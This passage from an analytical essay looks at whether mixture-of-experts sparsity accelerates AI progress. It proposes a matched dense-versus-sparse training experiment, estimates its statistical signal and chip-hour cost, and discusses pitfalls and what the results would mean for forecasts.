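| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |

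These gains came without a change in sparsity and equal about five months of progress at the recent pace. Other changes in training may have contributed, but those aren't due to sparsity either.

Reasoning training doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because progress also seems to have sped up among models without it. In Epoch's data, the best score among these models rose 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, then 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the change of pace may be smaller than it looks. Sparse designs were spreading among open models at the time, so they are a possible cause.

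But data was improving too. By August 2025, Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. Distillation was also lowering the compute that some models needed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of Ho's examples, combines nearly all of these changes. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad exam after about the same training compute. It has a mixture-of-experts design, but it also came out five years later, with newer data and reasoning training.

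Laboratories spent more on training over the period and also changed how they spent the money. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and put more of its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. AI tools may also have sped up the research. By Epoch's count, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

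A statistical analysis of released models can't isolate the effect of sparsity because so many causes overlap. It would also lack the activation ratios of most of the models at the top of the index.

### Epoch's case for experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ho and Whitfill argue for controlled tests to inform the debate about the returns to research effort on which a software intelligence explosion depends.

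They think the existing estimates rest on poor data. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which came from computer vision. Counting the staff and chips at leading companies misses academic research. For output, analysts have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. When Ho and Whitfill assumed that a fixed supply of chips would hold back automated researchers, their estimated returns fell to a third. This put all of them below the threshold for an accelerating feedback loop, including the central estimates from paper counts, which had been above it.

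Some researchers propose varying the training data while keeping the algorithm fixed, giving other researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they discover, and testing whether inventions that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They don't expect these experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether an invention works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

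Existing research on sparsity leaves a gap that new experiments could fill. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues repeated their largest runs, so it is unclear how much their results depend on chance. Sparsity is also easier to test than most causes of progress, because engineers can replace the experts with a dense layer and keep the text and the rest of the design the same. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and preferred to study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty with learning on the job. That may be a better way to forecast automation.

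### Designing the matched experiment

The experiment would compare a dense model with a mixture of experts with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12. Tian and colleagues' formula predicts multipliers of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 and 11.5 at 10^24. (If the logarithms for granularity are natural, the predictions are 4.3, 6.9 and 10.9.) In either case, the multiplier grows 1.6-fold for every hundredfold increase in compute, whereas a fixed gain would give the same multiplier at every budget.

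Researchers would train sparse models at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and dense models at the same budgets plus 10^23. A dense model would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to match the largest sparse one, so without the 10^23 run, they would have to extrapolate its loss from smaller models. Under the allocation rules of Tian and colleagues, the largest sparse model would have about 5 billion active parameters and train on 320 billion tokens, while the largest dense one would have about 32 billion parameters and train on 520 billion tokens.

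At each budget, they would train five sizes of each design to find the best size, then train that size twice more with different random starting parameters. They would also search for the best learning rate and batch size for each design at the two smaller budgets and extend the trend to the larger ones. They would measure every model's loss on the same unseen text, record the chip time, and test reasoning before and after an equal amount of reinforcement learning. The same models would provide evidence on the first, third and fourth measures in the table of predictions.

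### How large is the signal?

The multipliers look very different, but the losses are close. Suppose the dense model's loss is 2.60 at 10^20 FLOP and falls with the 0.05 power of compute. The table compares a growing multiplier with one that stays at 4.6. The last column repeats the calculation for a loss that can't fall below 1.4, with the same starting point and initial slope.

| Compute | Dense loss | Sparse loss, growing gain | Sparse loss, fixed gain | Difference | Difference with a floor of 1.4 |
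|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 2.07 | 1.87 | 1.91 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| 10^24 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 0.069 | 0.036 |

The experiment therefore has to detect a difference of 0.03 to 0.04 in loss at 10^22 FLOP. Whether it can do so depends on how much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random starts. Tian and colleagues don't report this variation, but they treated training settings as equally good if their losses were within 0.25%, which is about 0.005 at a loss of 2.

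If the random variation is also 0.005, the experiment can detect a difference of 0.030. The comparison uses four losses, one dense and one sparse at each of two budgets, and their errors combine to about 0.010, a third of that difference. With three runs of each model, the combined error falls to about a fifth of the difference. If the variation is 0.02, we would learn almost nothing from the same experiment, so the repeat runs at 10^20 FLOP should come first.

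If the loss has a floor, increasing compute a hundredfold to 10^24 FLOP would raise the difference only from 0.030 to 0.036. The main benefit would be checking that the trend continues at budgets closer to those of current models.

The trillion-token test by Tian and colleagues gives some support to a growing gain. The formula gives the sparse model in that test a multiplier of 4.4 at 10^20 FLOP. If the multiplier had stayed at 4.4, the sparse model's final loss would have been roughly 0.04 to 0.05 higher than that of the dense model, which used about seven times as much compute. The final losses differed by less than 0.01. But the 4.4 comes from a formula and not from a matched pair of models, so this is weaker evidence than repeated measurements with the same method at every budget.

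### What it would cost

Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 8 × 10^18 operations per hour. Assume that sparse models run at 12.4% of that speed, as Sarkar and colleagues calculated for one cluster, and that dense models run at 40%. A sparse run of 10^22 FLOP then takes about 10,000 chip-hours, and a dense run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 31,000.

The whole experiment would take about 350,000 chip-hours, including all the model sizes, repeats and 20 tuning runs per design at each of the two smaller compute budgets. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million. A cluster of 1,024 chips could finish in two weeks. Dense models account for more than two thirds of the cost because they have to be trained up to a larger compute budget. Researchers could save money by training fewer model sizes at 10^23 FLOP, but they might miss the best one.

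The next step is much more expensive. A sparse run of 10^24 FLOP would take about a million chip-hours, and a dense model that matched it would need 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 million chip-hours. The two runs would cost $18 million without tuning or repeat runs. A large laboratory could afford this, but few academic groups could.

### How the comparison could go wrong

Poor tuning can create or hide a trend. Tian and colleagues tuned both designs, but derived their tuning rules for sparse models from one design with a 7.8% activation ratio and checked them only for ratios between 4.7% and 10.9%. The most interesting predictions fall outside that range, at ratios of 3.1% and lower. If very sparse models need different settings, the formula understates their gain, and the error may change with the budget. The matched experiment should therefore tune the exact design it tests.

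Each design should also get the amount of text that suits it, drawn from the same collection, since equal amounts favour the dense model. A second set of runs could train both designs on a small collection, repeating the text as needed. If the multiplier grows with unlimited text but shrinks with limited text, the bottleneck is data.

Counting only FLOP would miss the hardware bottleneck. Suppose sparse models use 20% of the chips' speed at 10^20 FLOP but only 12.6% at 10^22, because the larger runs depend on slower links between machines, while dense models stay at 40%. The multiplier would grow as predicted when measured in FLOP, from 4.6 to 7.2, but would stay at 2.3 when measured in chip time. The researchers would also have to report the chips, links and software they used, since better software could restore the growth.

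Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that Ho discusses, the Transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic chart gives an advantage of about 13,600-fold at 10^23 FLOP. If the second measurement had been 20-fold, the line would give only 3,300-fold. The matched experiment would be much less sensitive to such errors, because its compute range is wider and its trend less steep. Still, a 10% error in the multiplier at 10^22 FLOP would become a 27% error at 10^25.

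The multiplier also depends on the choice of reference model. If an improved dense model needed 30% less compute at every budget, the sparse model's multiplier would fall from 4.6 to 3.2 at 10^20 FLOP and from 7.2 to 5.1 at 10^22, but it would still grow 1.6-fold between the two budgets. The multiplier's growth is therefore a better test than its size, provided researchers use the same modern reference recipe throughout.

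Researchers could also choose whichever reasoning benchmark supports their view. In the trillion-token comparison, the dense model scored 48.0 on the BBH reasoning test and the sparse one scored 35.7. But the sparse model led by 61.3 to 55.6 on a test of multi-step logic and by 29.8 to 23.7 on competition mathematics. With one run of each model, nobody can tell which of these gaps would recur. Researchers should choose the benchmarks in advance and compare average scores from several runs of each model.

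### Public evidence and private evidence

Anyone can follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the prices of commercial models. The activation ratios of open models are also public, and independent testers can measure what those models cost to run on given hardware. Public evidence on the compute multiplier and the gain from further halvings comes mainly from small experiments, along with a few larger runs by companies such as Ant Group. Public evidence on loss per hour comes largely from calculations and test runs for one type of cluster.

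AI laboratories have most of the other relevant measurements. They know how sparse their closed models are, how much of their chips' speed they use, and what a completed task costs them before profit margin. Some have probably compared dense and sparse designs using far more than 10^22 FLOP before choosing one, and those comparisons would be more informative than any public trend.

Outside evaluators have begun to see some private evidence, but they can't always publish it. METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and published its conclusions in November. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and it considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. It also called its estimate subjective and said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Anthropic redacted most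 of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment covers one company's research as a whole, so it provides little evidence about sparsity in particular.

### What should change a forecast

If the multiplier is the same at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, a forecaster should treat sparsity as a jump that has mostly happened and add nothing for it to future rates of progress. If the multiplier grows 1.6-fold over that range, as the formula predicts, the forecaster should expect progress to be only about 6% faster, the gain of three weeks a year calculated earlier.

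A much steeper trend would justify changing the forecast. To make progress a quarter faster, the multiplier would have to grow nearly eightfold for every hundredfold increase in compute, for example from 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP to 36 at 10^22. No published experiment shows growth close to that. A series of new sparse designs could also speed up progress this much if each beat the last by a wide margin when compared with the same dense model, so repeated matched comparisons would be useful evidence too.

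A multiplier that grows when measured in FLOP but stays flat or falls when measured in chip time, even on large groups of chips with fast links and good software, would suggest a bottleneck. It would be worse for sparse models if they reasoned less well than dense models at equal loss and the gap widened with model size, because faster links wouldn't fix that. Either result should lead a forecaster to expect less from sparser designs, but not necessarily from AI as a whole, since laboratories could respond by activating more of each model.
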